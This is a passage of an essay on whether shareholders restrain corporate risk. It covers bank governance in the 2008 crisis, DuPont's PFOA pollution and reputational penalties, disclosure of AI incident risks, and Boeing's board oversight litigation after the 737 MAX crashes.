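Customers could make an insurer offer extra security by threatening to take their business elsewhere, but people who live near a chemical plant have no such leverage. A company that is free to choose therefore has little reason to extend its shareholders' liability for its neighbors' benefit.

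Restrictions on branches kept American banks small, so Turner suspects that deposit insurance, rather than bank size, ended the rule there. Insurance also gave depositors much less reason to watch their banks. In *Why Bank Governance is Different*, Becht, Bolton and Röell (2011) describe how American savings institutions ran into trouble in the 1980s, when they had to pay high interest on deposits but still earned low interest on old loans. By then, neither the owners nor the insured depositors of troubled institutions had much to lose. These institutions gambled on junk bonds, which greatly increased the eventual cost to taxpayers. Regulators tightened capital requirements afterwards, but their attention later waned.

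### Shareholder-friendly boards and the crash of 2008

By the mid-2000s, professional investors owned much of the banking industry. They had the votes and staff that small shareholders lack, and many banks had the kind of board that shareholder-rights advocates recommend. If shareholder monitoring restrained risk, banks with such owners and boards should have done better in the 2008 crisis than others.

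In *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?*, Beltratti and Stulz (2009) examined 98 banks in 20 countries, each with more than $50 billion in assets. They used a commercial governance rating to score how favourable each board was to shareholders. Between July 2007 and December 2008, the banks' shares lost 54% on average, and banks with more shareholder-friendly boards generally lost more.

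The published version, *The credit crisis around the globe* (2012), adds that these banks were no less risky before the crisis and cut their lending more during it. In slides for a finance conference, Stulz (2012) reported that these banks had been closer to default in 2006 and said there was no theoretical reason to expect better-governed banks to take less risk.

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, looked for the reason in a larger group of 296 banks, brokers and insurers from 30 countries. They recorded the share of each firm owned by institutions such as mutual funds and pension funds at the end of 2006. Among otherwise similar firms, those with 10 percentage points more institutional ownership returned about 3 percentage points less to shareholders between January 2007 and September 2008.

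Firms with more institutional ownership had also taken more risk beforehand. On average, firms with ten percentage points more institutional ownership had an estimated chance of default about 14% higher at the end of 2006, and a more volatile share price in the three years before. The comparison accounted for each firm's size, debt, industry and country.

Erkens and colleagues suggest that the institutional investors had encouraged managers to take these risks. Managers often fear failure more than outside investors do, so pressure from investors can make a bank more dangerous, as it did with the hypothetical AI developer whose owners wanted a faster schedule.

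Another possible explanation is that institutions simply bought shares in riskier banks. Owners with more than 10% of the votes should have had the most influence, yet firms with such an owner did not have clearly worse returns or a clearly higher estimated chance of default. In a 2011 review of the research, Becht and colleagues found no direct evidence that shareholders had either insisted on more risk or opposed it. The evidence suggests that institutional owners did not restrain the banks and may have pushed some of them to take more risk.

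A fall in the share price is an imperfect measure of danger, as the results for independent directors, who do not work for the firm, show. Erkens and colleagues found that firms with more independent directors also had worse returns, even though they had not taken more risk before the crisis. These firms had, however, raised more capital during the crisis. When the researchers excluded the 57 firms that had raised capital, the link between independent directors and poor returns disappeared, while the link between institutional ownership and poor returns remained.

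Raising capital in a crisis is often good for a bank's lenders and bad for its owners. Suppose a bank owes $100 million and its assets will be worth either $110 million or $80 million, with equal odds. If its shareholders put in another $20 million, they get it all back in the good case, but it all goes to the lenders in the bad case. On average, the shareholders recover $10 million and the lenders gain the other $10 million.

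Directors who insisted on raising new capital therefore cost their shareholders money but may have made the firm safer for everyone else. Firms that raised more capital were somewhat less likely to disappear from the stock exchange during the crisis. Becht and colleagues note that Dick Fuld, who ran the investment bank Lehman Brothers, had ample opportunity to raise capital in the year before the bank failed and effectively chose not to.

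Several studies that Aldunate and colleagues cite found that when bankers' interests matched those of shareholders with limited liability, the bankers took excessive risks and hid losses. Together with the evidence from the Depression, these studies suggest that the effect of owners' influence depends on how much the owners can lose. Paying managers in shares may therefore make a bank safer when its shareholders face double liability and more dangerous when they do not.

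### Bad luck, pay and failed supervision

Beltratti and Stulz favoured a more innocent explanation for the losses, that shareholder-friendly boards made reasonable bets and were unlucky. The quarter of banks that did worst in the crisis lost 87% of their value on average after gaining 33% in 2006, while the quarter that did best lost 17% after gaining 8%. Investors had rewarded banks for businesses such as packaging loans into securities, and hardly anyone expected those businesses to fail so badly.

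If the losses were bad luck, the shareholders weren't reckless, but that doesn't mean they were good monitors. In 2006, investors bid up the shares of the banks that were about to lose the most. Shareholders can't restrain dangerous risk-taking if they mistake it for success, however much they stand to lose.

Another possibility is that managers enriched themselves at their shareholders' expense, which would mean that shareholders lacked control rather than caution. Becht and colleagues report strong evidence that American financial firms took more risk where executives received more in salary, bonuses and sales of their own shares, even after allowing for how closely the executives' interests matched the shareholders'. But DeYoung and colleagues, cited by Erkens and colleagues, found that banks changed executives' pay between 2000 and 2006 to encourage chief executives to pursue new and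 riskier opportunities. The boards, which represented shareholders, had at least approved these incentives.

Shareholders did eventually discipline managers. *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, an earlier version of the study by Erkens and colleagues, found that after large losses, chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs at firms where institutions owned a larger share. By then, the public was already paying. According to Becht and colleagues, European governments supported their banks mainly with guarantees, and by July 2009 this aid amounted to more than 20% of annual national output in Britain and 229% in Ireland.

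Supervisors, too, had failed to prevent this. Ireland's largest banks passed European stress tests before it emerged that they were insolvent. Beltratti and Stulz's early draft found that banks did better in countries with stricter capital rules and more independent supervisors, but the published version found that differences in regulation were generally unrelated to banks' performance. In *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (2012), they caution that their measures recorded supervisors' formal powers, and that supervisors who used those powers might have had a very different effect from those who did not. Comparing countries also cannot reveal a mistake that supervisors made in all of them.

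The one exception in their results is that large banks did better, and cut their lending less, in countries that put more restrictions on bank activities such as trading securities or selling insurance. Beltratti and Stulz found no evidence that these banks had looked safer beforehand. The restrictions may have kept them out of businesses that unexpectedly went wrong. If so, the restrictions worked even though neither supervisors nor shareholders had foreseen the danger. The drawback is that they would have kept banks out of those businesses even if they had turned out to be safe.

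## DuPont's pollution, and what share prices punish

Unlike most bankers before 2008, managers at the chemical company DuPont had clear warnings of the harm they might do. From 1951 to 2013, its Washington Works plant in West Virginia released perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), a toxic chemical used to make the non-stick coating Teflon, into the air, the ground and local drinking water. Lawsuits later forced DuPont to hand over thousands of internal documents. Shapira and Zingales (2026) used these documents in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* to work out what managers knew when they decided in 1984 to keep releasing PFOA, and whether that decision was good for shareholders.

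### What DuPont knew in 1984

By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company also knew that the chemical does not break down in the environment and builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, told DuPont about a study in which the fetuses of exposed rats developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven employees who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the authorities or the people living nearby.

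In 1984 DuPont sent employees to collect tap water from their own homes and from public places around the plant. The samples contained PFOA. That May, the heads of nine business units met with the chief toxicologist and some legal and scientific staff to consider three options: stop using PFOA, keep using it but build an incinerator to cut emissions, or keep using it and do nothing about emissions. The business heads understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They chose to continue without the incinerator, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

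The documents do not show managers deciding to hurt people. The memo of the meeting recorded a consensus that low, long-term exposure was not a health hazard, but the memo left out important evidence. Managers did not know how much harm PFOA would do, and they avoided finding out. When company scientists asked in 1991 for money to study its effects, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

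In 2012 an independent panel of scientists linked DuPont's emissions to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. By then, 3,500 of the 70,000 people who had drunk the contaminated water had at least one of these diseases, though some of them would have fallen ill anyway.

### Why polluting paid

Shapira and Zingales estimated what each option was worth in 1984. A payment due decades later costs a company much less in today's money, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. At 9.8% a year, the interest rate on American government bills at the time, a dollar due in 2017 was worth less than five cents in 1984.

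| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profits from making Teflon with PFOA | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 neighbours | $369 million |
| Legal penalties that DuPont paid up to 2017 | about $100 million |
| Cost of building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |

The estimate of the harm is deliberately low. It leaves out environmental damage, harm to anyone outside the six nearest water districts, and the suffering of people who fell ill but survived. Even by this estimate, the incinerator would have been worth building if it had prevented only a tenth of the harm.

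DuPont's shareholders would have paid for the incinerator, but other people bore most of the harm. A manager who cares only about shareholders' money will do without the incinerator if

B > π × (L + R)

where B is the money saved by not building it, π is the chance that the company is caught and punished, L is the legal penalty and R is the business it would lose through a damaged reputation. Shapira and Zingales first set R at zero. With B at about $19 million and L at about $100 million, the two sides are equal when π is 19%. If managers thought the chance of being caught was lower than that, polluting was the more profitable choice.

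They summarise the effect of delay by saying that a $1 billion penalty in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984. This simplifies the payments, which came to about $1.1 billion in several stages. In 2005 DuPont settled a lawsuit by local residents for a reported $107 million, plus a health study and medical monitoring worth about $350 million, and paid the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $16.5 million for withholding information. In 2017 it paid $670 million to settle the claims of the 3,500 people who were ill. At 9.8% interest, the 2005 payments were worth about $66 million in 1984 and the 2017 payment only $31 million. A single $1 billion penalty in 2017 would have been worth about $46 million in 1984, and polluting would have been profitable unless managers put the chance of being caught above 41%.

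Later claims would hardly change the result, because another $1 billion in 2023 would have added only about $26 million to the 1984 value of the penalties.

Nobody knows what chance the managers had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was probably below 19%, because four unlikely things had to happen before DuPont paid so much:

- A farming family whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who usually defended chemical companies. This lawyer, Robert Bilott, spotted a single passing mention of the chemical among tens of thousands of documents.
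- DuPont's own lawyers had written frankly about PFOA in emails, without realising that opponents in a lawsuit could obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to a poison claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- Bilott's team used a $70 million award to fund research, offering each resident $400 to take a blood test and answer questions. This produced the evidence that linked PFOA to the six diseases.

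If each event had a 50% chance and none depended on the others, the chance of all four would be 6.25%. This is weak evidence because almost any detailed chain of events looks unlikely afterwards, and other routes might have led to DuPont. The company had also agreed to the residents' settlement before the fourth event.

A better reason to think the risk was low is that chemical companies were reporting so little. In 1991 the EPA offered them a limited amnesty for risks they should have reported earlier, and they sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

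The decision is therefore hard to blame on managers neglecting their shareholders. Directors' bonuses depended on earnings, and executives held about 1.5 million share options. DuPont also scored well on standard measures of corporate governance. Shareholders did not know about the pollution, so they could not approve or reject the decision. But if they had read the memo and cared only about returns, they would probably have had good reason to agree with the decision.

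DuPont could also afford to pay. Its profits from Teflon were worth about three times the estimated harm to its neighbours' health, so limited liability had little to do with the outcome. If DuPont had expected to pay for the whole $369 million of harm when caught, a 5% chance of being caught would have been enough to justify the incinerator. The long delay and the secrecy made the expected penalty much smaller than that.

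### Why nobody stopped DuPont

People cannot sue over a chemical they have never heard of. The Tennants, a farming family, became suspicious only because DuPont had dumped large amounts of PFOA in a landfill next to their land. DuPont also worked to keep the danger secret. An in-house lawyer held workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA, and executives who received a 1994 memo on its effects had to return their numbered copies for shredding.

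Regulators did no better. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped to shape, treated chemicals already in use as safe. The EPA could not require testing of one unless it already had evidence of a substantial risk, and in practice most of that evidence had to come from the manufacturer. DuPont reported PFOA under several different names. When tests near the plant found PFOA above the company's own safety limit of one part per billion, DuPont raised the limit to 150.

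Enforcement was also weak. West Virginia's environmental agency fined DuPont $200,000 in 1997. The official who signed the state's first agreement with the company later joined the consultancy that DuPont had hired to carry it out. DuPont hired two former senior EPA officials to deal with regulators.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects reactors itself, but the EPA relied on DuPont for information, much as DuPont's shareholders did, so DuPont escaped scrutiny from both by withholding it. A 2016 law now requires the EPA to assess existing chemicals as well as new ones.

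Reputation could have restrained DuPont's managers only if someone had discovered the pollution, publicized it and been believed. Customers, investors or employers would then have had to care enough to stop dealing with the people responsible. The local newspapers depended on DuPont's advertising, and many of their readers depended on the company for work. When the Tennants sued DuPont, members of their church shunned them. National reporters began to take an interest in 2003, after the lawsuits had produced documents they could safely quote.

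By then, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no press coverage that linked the other ten to PFOA. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, went on to chair the boards of Bank of America and Shell, and both companies cited a commitment to sustainability as a reason for choosing him. DuPont moved the business that had used PFOA into a new company, Chemours, and now refers journalists' questions there.

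While bigger penalties would raise the cost of being caught, Shapira and Zingales warn that such penalties would also give companies more reason to hide what they know. They would prefer to give a share of the penalty to employees who report pollution. Such reports can help expose pollution. Bilott learned about PFOA because 3M announced that it would stop making the chemical, and 3M did so only after one of its employees had reported concerns to the regulator.

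### Measuring a reputational penalty

Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it seemed one of the companies least likely to behave this way, and they do not claim that its conduct was typical. Their case also provides little evidence of how investors respond once they do learn of a harm. Economists study that response with event studies, which estimate how much of a change in a share price is due to a particular piece of news.

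The researcher first looks at how a company's shares usually move with the rest of the market. This gives the return that investors would have expected on the day of the news:

expected return = a + b × market return

Here a is the share's usual return when the market stands still, and b is how strongly it responds when the market moves. The difference between the actual and the expected return is the abnormal return, which the researcher multiplies by the company's value to get a loss in dollars. The reputational penalty is the part of that loss that legal costs cannot explain:

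reputational penalty = abnormal loss in value − expected fines, damages and clean-up costs

Suppose a company worth $10 billion admits to a chemical leak. Its shares normally move one for one with the market, but that day they fall 3% while the market falls 1%. The abnormal return is −2%, or a loss of $200 million. If investors expect fines, damages and clean-up to cost $150 million, the remaining $50 million is the reputational penalty.

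The method works best when the news arrives suddenly and nothing else happens to the company that day. If investors had already heard rumours, part of the fall came earlier and the study won't count it. Researchers also can't observe what fines investors expected, so they usually use what the company eventually paid. Any error in that figure carries over into the estimate of the reputational penalty. An event study measures only what owners lose, so if the leak did $5 billion of damage to people who could never prove their case, none of it would appear in the result.

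Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) applied this approach to 478 violations of environmental law. The companies lost more market value than chance would explain, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, and companies with larger penalties tended to lose more. Investors appeared to lower their valuation of a company by little more than the legal costs they expected it to pay.

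Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the original result, then repeated the study with newer cases and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. In the newer cases, the typical legal penalty was larger in dollars but smaller relative to the companies' value, and share prices fell by less.

These averages may hide a few companies that lost a lot of business after a notorious spill. Both studies could also only include violations that came to light, and share prices don't react to pollution that stays secret, as DuPont's did for decades. The results still make it hard to argue that owners could replace the regulator here. If the legal penalty was what mainly hurt shareholders, abolishing it would have removed most of their financial reason to object to the pollution.

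### Customers can leave, but neighbours cannot

Investors respond very differently to accounting fraud. Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied companies that American regulators had pursued for misleading accounts, and reported in 2008 that the reputational loss averaged more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. That loss excludes the fall in share price that corrected for the false accounts.

The likely explanation is that fraud harms people who do business with the company. Investors who can no longer trust its accounts demand a higher return to lend to it or buy its shares. Suppliers may ask for payment in advance, and customers may doubt its other promises. They do this to protect themselves, so it doesn't depend on sympathy for the victims.

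A family with contaminated water, by contrast, probably had little business to take away from DuPont, and a manufacturer that bought Teflon got the same product whether or not DuPont burned its waste. Customers could still have boycotted DuPont out of concern for the family. Some people do choose products this way, but the environmental studies suggest that they seldom do so on a scale that investors notice. Shapira and Zingales add that shareholders may be content with harm to outsiders as long as it raises profits.

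DuPont treated its employees and its neighbours differently. It set strict exposure limits for employees and moved women out of the PFOA unit soon after it learned of the rat study. The 1984 memo assured managers that employees' exposure was below those limits but gave no such assurance about the community. An employer has reason to be more careful with employees than with neighbours, because it needs people who are willing to work for it and may find it harder to hide an illness among its own staff.

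Fraud and pollution differ in other ways, so comparing them is an imperfect test. Fraud casts doubt on everything a company has reported, whereas investors may already assume that a chemical company pollutes. But the explanation fits both results, and it is useful for sorting the harms that AI systems can do.

### Which AI harms reach the share price

If an AI agent deletes a client's database or an assistant leaks a firm's secrets, the client can switch to a competitor. The developer loses revenue even if nobody sues, so its shareholders have reason to want reliable products. A pensioner who loses money to a scammer with a cloned voice is in the same position as DuPont's neighbours. The pensioner may never have used the AI system and so can't hurt the developer by leaving, while the scammer is happy with the product and has no reason to leave. False news that weakens an election harms even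 more people, few of whom could prove a personal loss.

Some harms fall between the two. People who use a chatbot for free can stop using it if it gives them dangerous advice, but each brings in little money. A disaster on the scale that worries safety researchers would hurt both customers and outsiders. Customers would then have good reason to leave, but too late to prevent the harm.

Company filings suggest that this distinction matters in practice. American listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies that had built or used the systems, and checked whether each company had mentioned that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

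Companies had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. The same pattern appeared within individual companies, such as Alphabet, which had disclosed the risk for 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society.

Fraud by users was an exception. Companies never disclosed the relevant risk in 42% of cases, even though a developer might expect scams to damage its business. In most of these cases, an outsider or a user had misused the system, for example to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook. The victims bore the loss, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

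Disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But for harms to society, the share was still 96% over the period since the start of 2024. Allmendinger and colleagues could not see what the incidents cost, so a company might have left out a risk that mattered to its owners. They also matched incidents to filings generously, counting a general warning about a type of harm as disclosure.

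Studies of share prices support the same conclusion, but most of them concern companies that use AI. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked at American companies outside the technology industry after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next two weeks, shares in companies with poor ratings for environmental, social and governance practices did four percentage points worse than shares in those with good ratings. The gap was widest among companies more exposed to AI and most closely linked to how well they protected personal data. Careless handling of data can drive away customers and bring fines, so investors had a financial reason to worry.

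News about government policy may matter to investors too. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles by the type of AI risk they covered and tested whether each type was linked to share returns. The risk most clearly linked to returns tended to rise with political attention to AI and with clearer rules, which suggests investors were partly responding to regulation.

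There is less direct evidence about AI developers. The best-known example is a promotional video in which Google's chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer. According to *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures by AI applications, the mistake contributed to a $100 billion fall in the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nobody was hurt, but investors had learned that Google's product might be worse than they had hoped. A single case cannot show how much of the fall the mistake caused, but customers, and therefore shareholders, care about this kind of failure.

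*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21%, but it covers only five companies, none of them an AI developer. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang, which found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk, possibly because investors had already allowed for it. To test whether investors punish harm to outsiders less than harm to customers, researchers would need to compare the fall in share price with the legal cost for each type of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues list linking incidents to fines, lawsuits and share returns as future work.

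Such a study would face two difficulties. OpenAI and Anthropic account for many of the recorded incidents, but Allmendinger and colleagues had to leave them out because they were private. The listed developers are so large that an event study can easily miss the effect of one incident. A company worth $3 trillion whose shares commonly move by 1.5% in a day gains or loses $45 billion in that day for ordinary reasons. A lawsuit that will cost it $1 billion would lower the share price by about 0.03%.

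Fines that rise with a company's revenue would be easier for shareholders to notice. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited uses of AI, and Britain's communications regulator can fine online services up to 10%. But the authorities must first find out about the harm and trace it to the company, which took decades in DuPont's case. The AI Act helps by requiring providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. It does not require them to tell the public, so a regulator may learn about an incident long before shareholders do.

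## Boeing and the duty of directors to oversee safety

DuPont's pollution was probably profitable for its shareholders, but Boeing's shareholders lost heavily after two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed. The Lion Air crash in October 2018 and the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 346 people, and American regulators grounded the aircraft for twenty months. In 2020 Boeing put its costs at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion for litigation. Shareholders with that much to lose had good reason to want the company to be careful, so the case tests whether they could see the danger and act in time.

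### What the board had set up to hear about safety

The fullest account of the board's conduct comes from *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), a ruling in a lawsuit that shareholders brought against Boeing's directors. It sets out the shareholders' version of events. Morgan Zurn, a judge on the Delaware court that hears company disputes, had to assume at that stage that their specific claims were true, and the case settled before a trial could test them.

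In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a new fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus. Designing a new plane could have taken ten years, so Boeing put larger engines on its existing 737. The engines tended to tilt the nose up, and Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, a type named in more than 216 incident reports between 2004 and 2019. If the sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's engineers calculated that this could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but they assumed pilots would respond within four.

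The board approved the new aircraft in August 2011. According to three people at the meeting, no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety. None of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety, and the subject was not a regular item at board meetings. Employees could report concerns to an internal review group, but that group had no link to the board. In the summer of 2018, a manager at the 737 factory warned superiors that he was hesitant about putting his own family on a Boeing plane, but no such complaint reached the directors. Boeing could have done better by following the example of several large American airlines, which already had board committees for safety.

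The board did little more after the first crash. It first discussed the crash as a group 25 days later, on an optional call. In December it spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019 it decided to delay any investigation of its own, and the second plane crashed less than a month later. Throughout, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured directors that the aircraft was safe. They did not press him, even though newspapers had reported that Boeing never told pilots about MCAS.

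### What shareholders asked for

Shareholders could have demanded better oversight, but their public requests were about other things. Boeing's *2018 Proxy Statement* (2018), sent to shareholders before that year's annual meeting, lists four shareholder proposals, on lobbying, the right to call special meetings, an independent chair and the size of the board.

Boeing's *Notice of 2019 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2019) lists five more proposals, none of which was about safety. The closest, a proposal for an independent chair, mentioned the Lion Air crash and possible "faulty anti-stall protections", but only as an example of the day-to-day problems that the chief executive had to deal with. The other example was losses on a military tanker aircraft.

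Over three years, Boeing had returned $31.9 billion to shareholders, mostly through dividends and share buybacks, and invested $17.1 billion in research, development and equipment. One proposal in 2019 concerned buybacks, but its sponsor worried that they inflated executives' pay, not that they left too little money for engineering. No proposal in either year was about how fast Boeing built its planes.

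Large investors may have raised safety or production in private. Boeing reported that it had discussed "governance, executive compensation, and related matters" with many shareholders in 2018, which does not suggest that safety was a prominent topic. Investors could not have known about the faulty software before the first crash, but they could have noticed that none of the board's committees, as Boeing described them, was responsible for aircraft safety.

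Boeing's share price did not reflect the danger either. In February 2019, three months after newspapers reported on MCAS, Muilenburg told the board that the company's shares had recently closed at an all-time high.

Shareholders voted seven weeks after the second crash. Boeing's *Form 8-K* (2019) shows that they re-elected every director, each with at least about 94% of the vote. The proposal for an independent chair received about 35%, up from about 25% a year earlier, and the proposal on buybacks and pay received about 7%. Some shareholders were losing patience with how the company was run, but too few to remove any director.

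### A regulator that relied on Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve new aircraft in the United States, also failed. It delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. They know the aircraft best, and the agency would need many more engineers to check everything itself. But the employees depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion, and may come under pressure to approve its work.

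Boeing wanted the FAA to agree that pilots who already flew the older 737 could learn the new one on a tablet computer, because requiring simulator training would have made the plane harder to sell. The company changed MCAS so that the software could switch on more easily, but did not give the agency an updated safety assessment. The FAA then agreed to the cheaper tablet training and removed all mention of MCAS from its report on pilot training. Boeing later agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the government.

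Boeing's deception does not excuse what the FAA did after the first crash. The agency estimated that, without a software fix, the existing fleet would average one fatal crash every two to three years. It ordered changes to the flight manuals but let the planes keep flying. After the second crash, it was the last major aviation regulator to ground them.

The FAA's earlier penalties had also been small. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million, roughly its hourly revenue in 2018, to settle thirteen actual or potential cases over quality and safety, with more to pay if it failed to improve. After the crashes, some shareholders suspected that Boeing had too much influence over its regulator. ICCR's *Lobbying Expenditures Disclosure* includes a proposal for the company to disclose more about its lobbying. The proposal cites about $167 million in federal lobbying spending between 2010 and 2019.

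The directors argued in court that they had overseen safety by following the progress of the FAA's review. But the FAA was relying on what Boeing's employees told it, so neither the board nor the regulator was making a fully independent check. Regulators can check for themselves, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does by sending its own inspectors into reactors. And despite its mistakes, the FAA eventually grounded the aircraft over Boeing's objections, which neither the board nor the shareholders had done.

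### What the law asks of directors

Directors of Delaware companies have a duty to oversee the risks their company faces. Lawyers call it the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Directors can breach it by making no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or by knowingly ignoring those reports.

In both situations shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. If a board hears that a part fails too often and accepts a repair plan that any good engineer would have rejected, the directors have probably not breached the duty, because they tried to do their job even if their decision was foolish. Judges have called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

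The duty became somewhat stricter in 2019, when Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in a case about an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. Food safety was essential to the business, yet the board had no committee for it and received no regular reports on it. The court held that boards must be especially rigorous about such "mission critical" risks, and that a company's compliance with routine food regulations did not prove that its board was overseeing safety.

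An oversight suit is a derivative suit, which means the claim belongs to the company and the board normally decides whether to bring it. The directors would therefore have to decide whether to sue themselves. To sue without the board's consent, shareholders must first give specific reasons to think that most of the directors could not judge the matter fairly, usually because those directors would probably be found liable.

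To do that, shareholders need evidence of what happened in the boardroom, and they cannot use the lawsuit itself to get it. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility* explains that they must therefore build their case mainly through requests for company records. Delaware law gives them a limited right to inspect these records before they sue.

Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 44,100 documents totaling over 630,000 pages. Gaps in the records also helped them, because Zurn could infer that Boeing had no minutes of a serious discussion about aircraft safety. Boeing would have had every reason to hand over such minutes. *Max Oversight Duties*, a law journal article, calls the footnote about the records request the most important part of the decision. But the shareholders did not uncover everything on their own. According to their complaint,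 which the New York State Comptroller published, the records included material that Boeing had already given to Congress.

### The 2021 ruling and who paid

In September 2021 Zurn allowed the case against the directors to continue. The shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for overseeing aircraft safety and had ignored the warning from the first crash.

Emails helped show that the directors knew what they should have been doing. Five days after the second crash, one director, Arthur Collins, suggested devoting an entire board meeting to quality. He reminded David Calhoun, the lead independent director, that board meetings used to begin with product safety at another company where they had both been directors. Calhoun later told newspapers that Boeing's board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the plane, but neither claim was true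 on the facts before the court.

Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives. She also dismissed a claim against the directors for letting Muilenburg leave with about $38.6 million in stock awards, because they could reasonably have wanted to avoid a damaging public dispute.

Two months later the parties settled for $237.5 million, about 1.2% of the company's $20 billion in costs. The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability and insurance, reports that the directors' insurers paid all of it. The money went to Boeing, minus up to $29.7 million for the shareholders' lawyers. None of it went to the victims' families, who instead got money from Boeing's agreements with prosecutors. Those agreements set aside $500 million in 2021 and another $444.5 million in 2025.

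Insurance also removed much of the threat to the directors. If a director has a 1% chance of having to pay $5 million, the expected cost is $50,000, which is a good reason to ask more questions. With full insurance, the expected cost is zero, and the director risks only embarrassment and lost time. Insurers could restore some of the pressure by charging companies with careless boards more. But the company usually pays the premium, so shareholders would bear much of the cost instead of the careless directors.

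As part of the settlement, Boeing committed to several reforms:

- a board committee of independent directors to oversee aerospace safety
- an internal safety organisation that reports to the chief engineer and to that committee
- regular safety reports to the board
- at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety
- different people as chief executive and chair
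- an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns

The lawsuit was only partly responsible for these changes. Boeing created the safety committee in August 2019, about three months before the first complaint of this kind, and replaced Muilenburg as chair that October. The crashes and the grounding probably did more than the lawsuit to change the board, while the settlement made the changes harder to undo.

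### The door plug and the 2026 dismissal

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a nearly new 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. The plane landed safely, with eight people slightly hurt. Boeing's workers had removed four bolts to repair faulty rivets nearby and had not put the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs, and nobody recorded the removal or inspected the work.

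Pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued Boeing's directors and officers, arguing that a company that fails again after promising reforms should face stiffer liability (Bloomberg Government, *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit*, 2026). The judge from the earlier Boeing lawsuit dismissed the case in August 2026. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes a very different board from the one in the earlier lawsuit.

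| | Around the 2018 crash | Around the 2024 accident |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | Met at least 23 times in two and a half years |
| Aircraft safety at board meetings | Not a regular item | Discussed at every meeting |
| First meeting about the accident | Optional board call after 25 days | Safety committee met within a day |
| Result of the oversight suit | Continued, then settled | Dismissed |

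The pension funds could not claim that Boeing lacked a reporting system, so they argued that the board had ignored its warnings. They listed the warnings over 95 pages. Zurn found that many concerned ordinary business problems, such as hiring inexperienced workers after the pandemic. Others, such as reports of debris left inside aircraft, had no clear connection to the accident. The board had also heard that the FAA was taking action against Boeing, but the pension funds could not show that directors knew the action concerned missing records of removed parts.

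It was harder to dismiss the warnings about workers certifying manufacturing steps they had not completed correctly. The board heard in 2023 that the problem had stayed steady since 2021 and that efforts to fix it had not yet brought "meaningful improvement". Zurn still found no bad faith, because managers had been investigating the causes, retraining workers and reporting back.

The pension funds also objected to production targets that they said Boeing could not meet safely or lawfully. Zurn treated the targets as business decisions and noted that Boeing had sometimes delayed increases when it found defects. The FAA had less reason to defer to the board. Within three weeks of the accident, it stopped Boeing from expanding production of the 737 MAX beyond 38 planes a month. Its audit then identified 97 alleged failures to comply with its rules.

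A good argument for the dismissal is that directors would have a reason to ask for fewer reports if shareholders could use every frank one as evidence of disloyalty. But the ruling means that once a board has a working system, it can meet its duty by responding in good faith, even if the response fails. The law firm Debevoise advised clients in *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) that the decision should comfort companies with ambitious targets, provided they assess the risks and monitor them closely.

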